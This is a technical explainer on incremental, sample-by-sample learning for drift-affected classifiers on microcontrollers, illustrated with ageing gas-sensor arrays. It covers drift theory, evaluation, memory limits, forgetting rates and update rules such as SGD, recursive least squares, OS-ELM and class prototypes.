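# Incremental learning against drift in deployed classifiers on embedded hardware

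## What is drift, and what does learning from every sample mean on a small device?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a set of sensor readings, to one of several classes. Engineers usually build one by collecting example inputs, each labeled with its correct class, and training a model to reproduce the labels. They then copy the model to the device. This works as long as the device receives data similar to the training data. But as sensors age, machines wear and users change their habits, the data change and the fixed model loses accuracy. This change in the data is called drift.

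One response to drift is incremental learning, in which the device keeps adjusting the model with the samples it meets in use. This is harder on a microcontroller than on a server, because the learning has to share very limited resources with prediction. A microcontroller is a single-chip computer with a few kilobytes to a few megabytes of working memory and a power draw in milliwatts. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in devices of this size, most of them from after 2023.

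### Drift, in an ageing gas sensor

The electrical resistance of a metal-oxide gas sensor changes when gas molecules reach its surface. Each sensor responds to many gases, so designers combine several in an array, called an "electronic nose", and use a classifier to recognise each gas from the pattern of responses across the array.

The pattern of sensor readings changes over time. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) ran a commercial array of 62 sensors for 12 months under laboratory conditions. Within a day, a sensor's clean-air reading varied by 0.4 to 1.2% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Over the 12 months, it varied by 26 to 41%, depending on the sensor. Such changes come partly from ageing and chemical contamination of the sensing material, and partly from temperature and humidity.

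The formal definition of drift uses the joint distribution of inputs and labels, pₜ(x, y): the probability, at time t, of meeting input x together with label y. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between two times as any difference between the joint distributions at those times. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

pₜ(x, y) = pₜ(x) · pₜ(y | x)

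The first factor describes which inputs occur, and the second describes which label goes with a given input. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) lists three sources of drift: a change in the first factor, in the second, or in both.

Suppose a factory starts to use ethanol at higher concentrations. The sensor now gives readings that used to be rare, but each reading still corresponds to the same gas. Only p(x) has changed, which is called virtual drift or covariate shift. The ideal boundary between the classes has not moved, but a trained model may still do worse because its training data had few examples in the new range.

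Ageing, by contrast, can change the labelling rule p(y | x), which is real drift. Suppose a sensor reads about 10 units in ethanol and 14 in acetone, and a classifier puts the boundary at 12. If ageing adds 3 units to every reading, ethanol now reads 13 and the classifier reports acetone. The chemistry is the same, but a reading that used to mean acetone now means ethanol. The inputs have also shifted, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that the categories of drift often overlap in this way. Detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, because the raw readings show that values have risen but not that 13 now means a different gas.

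The set of classes can change too. If the factory brings in a solvent that was not in the training data, a fixed classifier can only mislabel it as one of the old classes. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) counts samples from unknown classes as a form of virtual drift.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Abrupt drift happens between one sample and the next, as when a technician replaces a worn sensor with one that is calibrated differently. Wear itself causes gradual drift, in the broad sense of a change in small steps over many samples. Some papers use the term more narrowly. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), for instance, uses "gradual" for a period in which samples come from both an old and a new distribution, and calls a smooth change such as wear "incremental". The broad sense covers both and avoids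 confusion with incremental learning. Drift may also recur, and *CaDrift* (2026) gives the seasons as the obvious example. Humid summer air shifts the readings of a gas sensor, and the next summer shifts them again, in addition to any effect of ageing in between. A single freak reading is an outlier rather than drift, and a good learner should not adapt to it.

Drift can make a fixed model much less accurate. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's widely used *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) holds 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken by 16 sensors over 36 months and divided into ten batches ordered by time. When training and test data came from the same batch, the accuracies published with the data ranged from 98.9 to 100%. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports accuracies of 85 to 89% on this dataset for classifiers trained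 on nine batches and tested on the remaining one. Even these figures probably overestimate how accurate a fixed model would be in use. Unless the test batch is the last one, the training data include measurements made after it, whereas a deployed device can learn only from the past.

### Learning one sample at a time

The simplest policy is to train the classifier once and never update it. Another is periodic retraining, in which engineers collect new labelled data, train a new model on a larger computer and install it on the device. Between installations the model stays fixed, and drift continues to reduce its accuracy.

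In incremental learning the existing model is the starting point for each update, and the device does not go back over all past data. In its purest form the procedure is a loop, which Gama and colleagues describe as predict, diagnose and update. For each time step t:

1. Take the new input xₜ and output the prediction ŷₜ = fₜ(xₜ), where fₜ is the current model.
2. Receive the true label yₜ and compute the loss, for example 0 if the prediction was right and 1 if it was wrong.
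3. Compute the next model fₜ₊₁ from fₜ and the pair (xₜ, yₜ).
4. Discard the pair and wait for xₜ₊₁.

Step 2 is optimistic, since in many applications labels come late, cost money or never arrive. Step 4 is optional. Many incremental methods keep selected old samples, or wait for a small batch before updating.

Methods that learn from each sample as it arrives are still unusual for gas sensors. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, compare 22 earlier methods of drift compensation and mark only four as updating sample by sample. Most of the others work on batches, which need memory to store the accumulated data and computing power to process them. Dong and colleagues see these demands as the main obstacle to running such methods on small devices. Methods described as online often fill a small buffer first, which reduces the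 demands but doesn't remove them.

The number of labelled samples a device needs depends on the model, but it can be small. In *Online gas classification at the edge*, Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026) trained a small network with one-bit weights to distinguish ethylene, methane and carbon monoxide. After one labelled exposure to each gas, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 80% after seven exposures per gas and 87% after sixteen, which was close to its maximum. The network was trained from scratch, so the results make quick recalibration of an aged sensor plausible but do not test it.

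### Measuring a model that keeps changing

A model that changes with every sample has no single accuracy. The usual solution is test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, which follows the loop above. Each sample first serves as a test, before the model has seen its label, and then as training material. The accuracy is the average over the stream:

accuracy after n samples = (number of correct predictions among the first n) / n

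Every prediction is an honest one, and there is no need to set any data aside for testing.

When there is drift, ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data and splits them at random, gives a classifier an easier test than it will meet in use. In *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for disease screening with an electronic nose, a model trained to predict which of 71 days a measurement came from, using only the raw sensor data, had a median error of two to three days. The readings therefore strongly reflect their date, and a random split puts samples from the same few days in both the training and test sets.

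Test-then-train has its own weakness because it averages accuracy over the whole stream. A model that is right 95% of the time in the first half of a stream and 65% in the second averages 80%, the same as a model that stays at 80% throughout, but the first is much worse for a device that must run for years. Each new sample also counts for less in the average as the stream grows, so a recent collapse in accuracy may barely change it. In *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) therefore argued for an error estimate that favours recent samples, either by averaging over a recent window only or by giving older samples steadily less weight.

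Researchers rarely run these tests on the device. They usually replay a recorded stream on an ordinary computer, so a published accuracy is evidence about the method but not yet about how it performs in the field.

### Three situations after deployment

"The data change after deployment" covers several different problems. Pavan and colleagues sort the literature by the kind of change, and distinguish three situations.

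In the first, the distribution changes once, at deployment, and is stable from then on. Their example is a voice-controlled device that learns a wake word chosen by its owner and needs no further adaptation. Here the device can collect a set of samples, learn from them all at once and then stop learning permanently. Researchers test the updated classifier on separate data from the new conditions.

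The second is continuing drift. The distribution keeps changing throughout the device's life, and the model can forget earlier conditions or give them less weight. Examples are a pressure sensor whose calibration has to follow changes in its environment, and the ageing gas sensor, which no longer needs a classifier that works on its readings from two years ago. Test-then-train is the standard measure for this case.

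In continual learning, the third, the device has to learn new classes or tasks over time and keep the old ones. For example, a brain-machine interface that learns new motor commands must still recognise the first ones. A model that trains only on new data can lose its earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Testing therefore takes more work, because researchers need a separate test set for each stage and use it again after every later stage.

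The second and third situations have the same mathematical definition, a change in pₜ(x, y) at some time after deployment. They differ in whether what the model learned before the change still matters, which is a judgement about the application and not always clear-cut. A gas sensor that is exposed to a new solvent has to learn it without forgetting the other gases, even while the old readings for all of them go out of date. With seasonal drift, what the model forgets in autumn would have been useful the next summer.

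Continuing drift has received the least attention of the three. In the survey's tables, six of the roughly 70 works address it. Only two of those start from a real application, and both concern sensor calibration.

### The parts of an on-device learner

Pavan and colleagues describe every such system in terms of four parts:

- **Feature reduction** turns the raw input into a shorter list of numbers. For images and sound this is usually a frozen feature extractor, a pre-trained network whose weights stay fixed on the device. Simple sensor signals may need no reduction at all.
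- **The sample buffer** holds samples for learning. It comes with one rule for which samples to admit and another for when to start an update. In the pure loop above, its capacity is one.
- **The classifier** produces the prediction from the reduced input.
- **The update rule** changes the classifier on the basis of what is in the buffer.

The division is useful because each part needs memory and time, and an increase in one can cancel a saving in another. Many published memory figures cover only the classifier and the update rule, and leave out the buffer, which is often the largest item.

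### The hardware, and why peak RAM decides

The processors in this literature range from one inside a sensor package to chips with several cores. The figures in the table come from the survey by Pavan and colleagues. The power figures, except those for the parallel chips, are estimates from manufacturers' datasheets rather than measurements made during learning.

| Class | Clock speed | RAM | Active power |
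|---|---|---|---|
| In-sensor processor | 5–10 MHz | 8 kB | about 1 mW |
| Cortex-M0 microcontroller | 48–133 MHz | 20–264 kB | 10–50 mW |
| Cortex-M4 microcontroller | 64–180 MHz | 60–400 kB | typically 20–60 mW |
| Cortex-M7 microcontroller | 84–480 MHz | 64–512 kB | 100–600 mW |
| Parallel low-power chips | 100–400 MHz | 15 kB–64 MB | 10–66 mW |

Arm designs the Cortex-M cores, which many chip makers use. The M0 has no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, the usual number format for training, so it must be emulated in software. The M4 and M7 have this hardware, making it practical to train at least parts of a neural network on them. Parallel chips such as the GAP9 spread the work over a cluster of up to nine small cores, which can save a lot of power. Juny Pina and colleagues cite about 2 mW for one step of their gas classifier on a parallel chip, against 20 mW for a comparable system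 on a Cortex-M4. Parallel chips are also harder to program, cost more and are hard to obtain outside research groups with links to their developers.

All of these devices have two kinds of memory. Flash keeps its contents when the power is off and holds what does not change, such as the program and the weights of a frozen feature extractor. RAM is the working memory. During an update it has to hold the changeable part of the model, the input, the sample buffer and the intermediate results of the calculation, all at the same time. Peak RAM is the largest amount that the system needs at any one moment, and the condition for feasibility is that

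feature reduction + buffer + classifier + update rule ≤ RAM of the device

at every time step. A slow clock only delays an update, which an application may be able to tolerate. An update that needs more RAM than there is cannot run. The real limit is also lower than the figure on the datasheet, because the firmware and the rest of the application take their share. Buschjäger, Gunasekara and Gomes (2026), in *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems*, contrast this with small Linux computers such as the Raspberry Pi 5, whose gigabytes of memory leave room to store and reuse old samples.

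Each measurement in the 36-month gas record has 128 numbers, or 512 bytes at four bytes per number. A linear classifier for six gases, with one weight per number and an offset for each gas, takes 3.1 kB. The classifier and a single sample would in principle fit into the 8 kB of the in-sensor processor. A buffer of 200 old samples adds 102 kB, too much for the smaller Cortex-M0 boards, and the whole record takes up 7.1 MB, many times the RAM of any Cortex-M device in the table.

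## Why does constant updating track gradual change, and how fast should a model forget?

A microcontroller cannot store years of sensor readings, and training on all of them would be a mistake under drift anyway, because the old ones describe conditions that no longer hold. Training on only a few recent readings avoids this staleness but adds noise, because chance variation in a small sample carries over into the model. How fast a model should forget depends on the balance between these two errors. For gradual drift, a short calculation gives the best balance.

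### A window of recent samples

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) splits the error of a classifier trained on only the last r samples into a statistical part and a drift part.

The statistical error arises because the r samples are a random draw, so the classifier that does best on them is not quite the best one for the distribution they came from. This error shrinks as 1/√r, like the error of an average. It grows with the VC dimension d, a measure of the complexity of the class of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the models can split into two classes in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine inputs and an offset has d = 10.

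For the drift error, let D be the most by which drift can change the error rate of any classifier in the class between one sample and the next. Over r samples, error rates can then change by at most D·r. Leaving out constant factors, the sum is

excess error ≤ √(d/r) + D·r

where the excess error is the error above that of the best classifier in the class for current conditions. A longer window lowers the noise term √(d/r) and raises the staleness term D·r. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

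−½ · √d · r^(−3/2) + D = 0, which gives r = (d / (4D²))^(1/3)

With this window the noise term is about 1.26 (dD)^(1/3) and the staleness term about 0.63 (dD)^(1/3), so the bound is about 1.9 (dD)^(1/3). The table shows the bound for d = 10, with the best window for each drift rate in bold.

| Window r | Bound at D = 0.00001 | Bound at D = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | **0.19** |
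| 2,900 | **0.09** | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | above 1 (no guarantee) |

When drift is ten times faster, the best window shrinks from about 2,900 samples to 630 and the bound roughly doubles. A window of 2,900 samples would be a poor choice for the faster drift because its bound would be 0.35. Because the constants are missing, these figures show how the error scales but do not predict a particular device's accuracy.

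Because of the cube root, halving the bound requires a D eight times smaller. D measures drift per sample, but a sensor ages with time, so a device can reduce D by collecting more labelled samples each day. This helps only if the extra samples carry new information, and readings taken a second apart mostly repeat each other.

Long windows also take a lot of memory. A linear classifier that separates two gases using all 128 numbers in each sample of the 36-month gas record has d = 129. At D = 0.00001, its best window is about 6,900 samples. Storing them takes 3.5 MB, about seven times the 512 kB of RAM on the largest Cortex-M devices that Pavan and colleagues list.

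Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no algorithm using the same data can improve much on this bound in the worst case, because every algorithm has an error of at least the same order on some drifting distributions.

The bound improves if the labels are free of noise. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) study a setting where the input distribution stays fixed, every label is correct and only the labelling rule drifts. D is then the probability that the old and new rules disagree on a random input. The noise term falls to about d/r, ignoring logarithms, because a single mistake counts against a classifier and the learner doesn't have to compare error counts as it would with noisy labels. The best window becomes √(d/D) and the bound becomes 2√(dD). For d = 10 and D = 0.00001, the best window is 1,000 samples and the bound is 0.02.

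Real labels contain errors. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where each label may be wrong with a probability that varies from input to input but stays below one half. In principle the excess error can still scale with the square root of D, but achieving this can take exponential time. The paper's fast algorithm for linear classifiers scales with the cube root of D. The paper also gives evidence that no fast algorithm can do better, assuming a conjecture about computational hardness. The cube root is therefore the realistic rule for a small device with imperfect labels.

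### A running average

A device can forget gradually without storing a window at all. To track the mean of a quantity x, it keeps one number w and updates it with each new reading:

w ← w + a(x − w)

The step size a lies between 0 and 1. After many updates, a reading k steps old has weight a(1 − a)^k, so its influence fades steadily.

Suppose that the true mean rises by v with every sample, and that single readings scatter around it with standard deviation s. The error of w again has a stale part and a noisy part:

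- **Lag.** If w is a distance L behind the mean, an update closes a·L of the gap on average, while the mean moves on by v. The two balance at L = v/a.
- **Noise.** An update multiplies the existing variance V by (1 − a)² and adds a²s². These balance at V = a·s²/(2 − a), which is about a·s²/2 for small a.

The mean squared error is therefore about

a·s²/2 + v²/a²

and it is smallest at a = (4v²/s²)^(1/3).

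If ageing adds 3 units over 3,000 samples of each gas to the sensor that reads 10 units in ethanol and 14 in acetone, then v = 0.001. With s = 1 unit, the best step size is (0.000004)^(1/3), or about 0.016.

| Step size a | Noise (standard deviation) | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a classifier keeps one running mean per gas and puts the boundary halfway between them. With exact means and normally distributed noise, it would misclassify 2.3% of readings. The best step size leaves this figure almost unchanged, and a step size of 0.1 raises it only to about 2.4%. At 0.001, the boundary ends up about 1 unit behind and the error rate rises to about 8%. Nearly all of these errors are ethanol reported as acetone. In this example, forgetting too fast is much safer than forgetting too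 slowly. The advantage is smaller with many inputs, because the noise in all the running means adds up.

A running average with step size a has the same noise and lag as a plain average over the last 2/a readings. At a = 0.016, one stored number replaces a window of 125 readings. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) also arrives at a cube root, deriving a minimum error proportional to s^(2/3)·v^(1/3) for a window average of a drifting quantity. A classifier can also use a running average to track how often each class occurs, and *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) finds the same tradeoff between noise and lag in that use.

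*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of tracking a single drifting quantity with Gaussian noise. Over a certain range of drift rates, a well-chosen constant step size comes within a constant factor of the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve, even one that also sees future readings.

Khodadadian also covers noise that persists from one reading to the next, as when a humid hour raises all of a gas sensor's readings. If the noise in successive readings has correlation χ, and the correlation falls geometrically as readings get further apart, the noise term grows by a factor of up to (1 + χ)/(1 − χ), which is 19 for χ = 0.9. With a factor of 19, the best step size in the gas example would fall from 0.016 to about 0.006, and the typical error would rise from 0.11 to about 0.29 units. Step sizes tuned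 for independent noise are therefore too large for many real sensors.

### Why the step size must not shrink to zero

For data that do not drift, the standard advice is to reduce the step size over time. With a = 1/t at the t-th sample, w is the plain average of all samples so far, and its squared error, s²/t, tends to zero.

The same schedule fails under drift. The plain average of t readings lags the current mean by about v·t/2, which grows with each reading. In the gas example, the lag reaches 1.5 units after 3,000 samples, enough to misclassify nearly a third of ethanol readings. By then the step size is 0.0003, so new readings hardly move the average. *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning* (2016) describes this as turning off adaptation and recommends a constant step size for models that must keep learning.

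The argument extends from averages to classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on the latest sample. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the expected squared distance between the current weights and the best ones. Up to constants, the bound is

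(1 − μa)^t · (initial squared distance) + a·s²/μ + (v/(μa))²

Here s measures the noise in the gradients, v is the distance the best weights move per step, and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The initial error decays, but the errors from noise and lag remain.

A large step size is still useful at the start, when the weights may be far from the best ones. Cutler and colleagues propose a schedule that runs in stages and moves the step size halfway towards the best constant value after each one. When drift is slow compared with the noise, this reaches the final accuracy sooner than using that small constant value from the beginning.

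The proof requires a loss with a single minimum and some curvature in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this condition, but neural networks generally do not.

Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, makes tracking harder. It adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, which speeds up training on fixed data, but under drift the earlier steps point to where the best weights used to be. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) shows that, for a given step size, momentum multiplies the bound's noise term by 1/(1 − β), a factor of ten at the usual β = 0.9. Momentum also requires smaller steps for stability. In the paper's experiments, on drifting regression problems and a small neural network, tracking with momentum got worse as drift or β increased, while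 plain gradient descent was comparatively robust. Leaving momentum out also saves one stored number per weight.

### Choosing how fast to forget when the drift rate is unknown

All these formulas need the drift rate, which a deployed device does not have and cannot easily measure, because it receives only one sample from the distribution at each moment.

Test-then-train accuracy is an incomplete guide to how a classifier will perform on the next sample. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) shows that average performance over T past samples predicts performance on the next one only up to an error of order 1/√T plus the average drift per step. Drift can change performance on the next sample by about that much without being statistically detectable in the past results.

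Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without estimating the drift. Their algorithm only tests whether a longer window would help:

1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compare the last r samples with the last 2r, and find the classifier whose error rates on the two sets differ most.
3. If chance could explain the difference, double r and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and train on the last r samples.

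For step 2, the algorithm flips the labels in the newer half of the 2r samples and trains a classifier on both halves. If both halves come from the same distribution, the flipped labels contradict the others and no classifier does much better than guessing. A classifier that does well is evidence of drift.

The error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. The proof has large constants, including factors of 21, so the guarantee is more about how the error scales than about the exact window. Adapting the window to the data has a clear advantage when drift is slower than expected. With no drift, the window grows to cover the whole history and the error keeps falling, whereas a window fixed in advance from a cautious estimate of D would discard most of that history.

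*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) addresses a related task, estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. The earlier method is overly cautious partly because it assumes worst-case noise. The newer method estimates the noise from the data, so it can choose a better window when a few outcomes account for most samples.

These guarantees are hard to use on a microcontroller. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm needs the stored samples and a new round of training at every doubling, and for many types of model the exact training problem is computationally hard. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of training runs from about log n, for n stored samples, to one, but still needs the history in memory. Its method applies a wavelet transform, which rewrites a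 sequence as averages and differences over short and long spans. It then sets to zero any differences too small to distinguish from noise and rebuilds the latest value from the rest.

An option that needs fewer resources is to run several running averages side by side. Khodadadian uses step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and gives more weight to the averages with the smallest past errors. For a stream of 3,000 samples, this takes 13 averages, or 52 bytes per tracked quantity instead of 4. The total squared error is at most that of the best single average plus a penalty that barely grows with the length of the stream. However, scoring the averages requires an additional unbiased observation of the true value at every step.

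Another approach learns the forgetting rate itself. *Learning to Forget* (2026) adjusts how quickly each weight of a model decays towards zero. On an artificial tracking problem with 20 inputs, some irrelevant, gradient descent with one step size for all weights had the largest error. Learning a separate step size for each weight reduced the error substantially, and learning the decay rates as well reduced it further.

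Practical systems often use a few fixed windows as a compromise. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares training windows of 100 to 2,000 samples for a model that detects unusual data. After a drift, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but eventually performed better. The final system combines models with windows of between 1,000 and 3,000 samples, an approach that would multiply the memory needed on a small device.

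### Late labels and sudden jumps

The window guarantees assume that samples are independent and that each label arrives before the next prediction. If labels arrive k samples late, even the newest training sample is k steps old. This adds about D·k to the window bound and v·k to the lag of a running average. In the gas example, a delay of 1,000 samples adds one unit of lag, about 16 times the lag caused by the best step size.

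Most of the labels also have to be correct. The bounds of Mazzetto and Upfal allow for noisy labels, but they measure error against the labels the learner receives. If a faulty reference instrument gradually starts to mislabel ethanol as acetone, a learner that tracks well will learn the same mistake.

Even with perfect labels, a classifier tracking drift at a steady rate will always get some fraction of its predictions wrong. Hanneke and colleagues show that the share of mistakes can fall to zero if the total drift grows more slowly than the number of samples. They prove that this condition is also necessary for linear classifiers in a simple two-dimensional setting.

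The small-step assumption fails when a technician replaces the sensor. If the 3 units of change arrive at once, the running means start 3 units behind. With a step size of 0.016, the average ethanol reading is back on the correct side of the boundary after about 26 labelled samples of each gas. With a step size of 0.1, it takes four. Khodadadian's bound adds up the squares of the individual changes, so a single jump of 3 units contributes 9, while 3,000 steps of 0.001 contribute only 0.003.

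After a jump, a fixed window of 2,900 samples contains some outdated data until 2,900 new ones have arrived. An adaptive window can shrink to the samples collected since the jump, so the learner recovers about as fast as one starting from scratch. For d = 10, the noise term √(d/r) is 0.32 after 100 new samples and 0.1 after 1,000. The guarantee of Hanneke and colleagues explicitly covers occasional jumps.

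A change detector can also trigger the removal of old data, although *The Window Dilemma* (2026) points out that most detectors have their own window length that someone must set. Waiting for a trigger delays updates when drift is gradual. In the failures that *AdaptLSTM* (2026) analyses, updates typically began 30 to 50 steps after the drift did. A permanently large step size avoids this delay, but it gives every sample, including any from an attacker, more influence over the model.

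## How do simple classifiers learn from one sample at a time?

Window lengths and step sizes set how fast a classifier forgets. The type of classifier determines what an update changes and how many resources it uses. Several simple types can learn from a single sample with a few lines of arithmetic, without training a deep network.

This section uses one example to compare the classifiers. Each sample has 64 features, which may be sensor readings or the output of a frozen feature extractor, and comes from one of six gases. Each number takes four bytes. The operation figures below count only multiplications, and the memory figures cover only the parts of the classifier that change during learning.

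### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has one weight for each combination of feature and class, for a total of 384 weights, or 1.5 kB, excluding the offsets. It computes a score for each class by multiplying the 64 features by that class's weights and adding up the products, then predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the six scores into probabilities p_c that sum to 1.

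Stochastic gradient descent then changes the weights w_c of every class c:

w_c ← w_c + a(y_c − p_c)x

Here a is the step size, x is the input, and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the true class had a probability of 0.5, the update adds 0.5a·x to its weights and subtracts smaller multiples of x from the weights of the other five classes. If the probability was already 0.99, the weights hardly change. The update takes about 390 multiplications, almost the same as the 384 for a prediction. The device can then discard the sample.

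An early rule of this kind is least mean squares, which Widrow and Hoff proposed in 1960. It uses the raw scores in place of the probabilities. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, describe it as a rule of minimal disturbance, meaning that it makes the smallest weight change that reduces the error on the current sample by a given fraction.

In both rules the change is a multiple of x, so old knowledge fades only in the directions in which new inputs vary. This can make learning very uneven. For noise-free labels and inputs scaled to length 1, Peng and Vidal give a bound on the expected squared distance between the current weights and the correct ones. With every sample, the bound shrinks by the factor

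1 − a(2 − a)m

where m is the mean squared size of the input in the direction in which it varies least. If the inputs vary equally in all 64 directions, m is 1/64, and at a = 1 the bound halves every 44 samples. Noisy labels require smaller steps, and at a = 0.1 halving takes about 230 samples. If the readings of many sensors rise and fall together, some differences between sensors may vary very little. With m = 0.0001, halving takes about 6,900 samples even at a = 1. Those small differences may be exactly what distinguishes two gases.

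Linear classifiers were among the first to learn on microcontrollers. Sudharsan (2022), in *On-Device Learning, Optimization, Efficient Deployment and Execution of Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained two-class models with a modified stochastic gradient descent and combined them to separate more classes. The standard combination uses one model for each pair of classes, so six gases would need 15 models with 960 weights in total, or 3.8 kB. The thesis also includes a filter that balances the classes in a stream before the update. Balance matters for linear models because every sample changes the weights of all classes, so a long run of ethanol readings can make the classifier worse at recognizing the other gases.

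### Recursive least squares

Recursive least squares learns much faster when features are correlated. Besides the weights, it keeps a 64 by 64 matrix P, which is large in the directions about which past inputs have provided little information. The update takes larger steps in those directions. For each class, the method fits the scores to targets of 1 and 0 by minimising

sum over past samples i of λ^(t−i) · (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

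The forgetting factor λ is at most 1, so a sample k steps old has weight λ^k. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) gives the update in two equations. Arranged for a small device, it has four steps:

1. Compute u = Px (4,096 multiplications).
2. Compute the gain k = u / (λ + x·u) (128).
3. For each class, set w_c ← w_c + k(y_c − w_c·x) (384, if the scores are left over from the prediction).
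4. Set P ← (P − kuᵀ)/λ, where kuᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of k and an entry of u (8,192).

The total is 12,800 multiplications, 33 times as many as for stochastic gradient descent. But the method has no step size to tune, and its weights after each step exactly match those from training on the whole weighted history, apart from the effect of the starting values.

The matrix takes 16 kB, and its size grows with the square of the number of features, reaching 66 kB with 128 features and 262 kB with 256. Extra classes take little memory because all classes share P, so a seventh gas would add only 64 weights.

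Storing P in 16-bit numbers halves its memory. *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026) gives about 8 kB for a matrix of this size, although the coarser rounding makes numerical errors more likely. P is also symmetric, so a device can store one triangle of it at full precision in 8.3 kB, which reduces the update to about 8,800 multiplications. For much larger models, *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026) replaces the full matrix with a low-rank approximation. In one experiment, a 35.9 MiB approximation matched the accuracy of a 385 MiB matrix. Both are far too large for a microcontroller, but the result suggests that much of the matrix is redundant when there are many features.

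Choosing λ is like choosing a window length, because it sets how quickly old samples lose their weight, and at λ = 1 they never do. At λ = 0.999 a sample's weight halves about every 690 steps, and the noise is similar to that of a plain window of 2,000 samples. The step size of 0.016 that suited a single drifting mean corresponds to λ = 0.984, or a window of about 125 samples. That is too few to fit 64 weights per class reliably, so a model with more weights has to forget more slowly.

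Discounting old samples by a constant factor suits gradual drift, but after an abrupt change the weights are temporarily a compromise between old and new conditions. Peng and Vidal illustrate this with two samples of a single feature. A weight of 2 fits the sample with input 2 and target 4, and a weight of 1 fits the sample with input 1 and target 1. Least squares that counts both samples equally gives a weight of 1.8, which fits neither.

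The Kalman filter extends the method with a model of how the best weights move from one step to the next. This could help if engineers know how a sensor ages, but the filter also needs a matrix of the same size. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) describes how forgetting can let parts of P grow without limit, which can make the model unstable.

### A random layer in front: the online sequential extreme learning machine

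Linear scores can only produce flat boundaries between classes. An extreme learning machine produces curved ones by first passing the input through a layer of hidden nodes with fixed random weights. Training changes only the output weights. The online sequential version, OS-ELM, updates them by recursive least squares, using the hidden nodes' outputs in place of x.

The original OS-ELM gives all past samples equal weight. *Adaptive Online Sequential ELM for Concept Drift Tackling* (2016) classed it as non-adaptive because it does not address drift, for example when new features or classes appear. In *A Neural Network-Based On-device Learning Anomaly Detector for Edge Devices* (2019), Tsukada, Kondo and Matsutani added a forgetting factor and updated the model after every sample. Updating on k samples at once requires inverting a k by k matrix, which reduces to a single division when k is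 1. Without forgetting, updating one sample at a time gives the same final weights as updating on several at once.

By their operation count, one full step, including the prediction, takes about 21,400 multiplications for the example with 64 hidden nodes. The four steps above reduce this to about 17,300, even with forgetting, by avoiding some repeated work. The random weights take 17 kB but can stay in flash, so only 18 kB has to be changeable, the same as for recursive least squares. The circuit that Tsukada and colleagues designed would need another 34 kB of working memory at this size to hold intermediate results, but software that overwrites P in place avoids most of this.

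The OS-ELM system detected anomalies by learning to reproduce normal inputs. When the data did not drift, networks trained by backpropagation scored about 0.01 to 0.03 higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the definition of normal changed repeatedly and all models learned one sample at a time, the OS-ELM system did better. *Green-ELM* (2026) still uses the same recursion to update a network with random projections, but on small batches.

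### Class prototypes

A prototype classifier stores one typical input per class, usually the mean m_c, and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. The classifier with one running mean per gas, used earlier to illustrate step sizes, is the one-feature version. After a sample of class c, the update is

m_c ← m_c + a(x − m_c)

Learning from one sample takes 64 multiplications because only one prototype moves. The six prototypes occupy 1.5 kB, and a prediction takes 384 multiplications. The boundary between two classes is flat and lies halfway between their prototypes, as in a linear classifier with particular weights. A prototype classifier does not account for how widely each class is spread, so it works best when the features separate the classes into compact groups of similar size.

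The influence of old samples decays separately for each class. At a = 0.016, the influence of an ethanol reading halves after 43 further ethanol readings, however many readings of other gases come in between. Readings of common gases therefore don't erase the prototype of a rare gas, but that prototype goes out of date as the sensor ages. A device could correct the prototypes of rare gases by the shift it measures in the common ones, but only if ageing shifts all gases by a similar amount.

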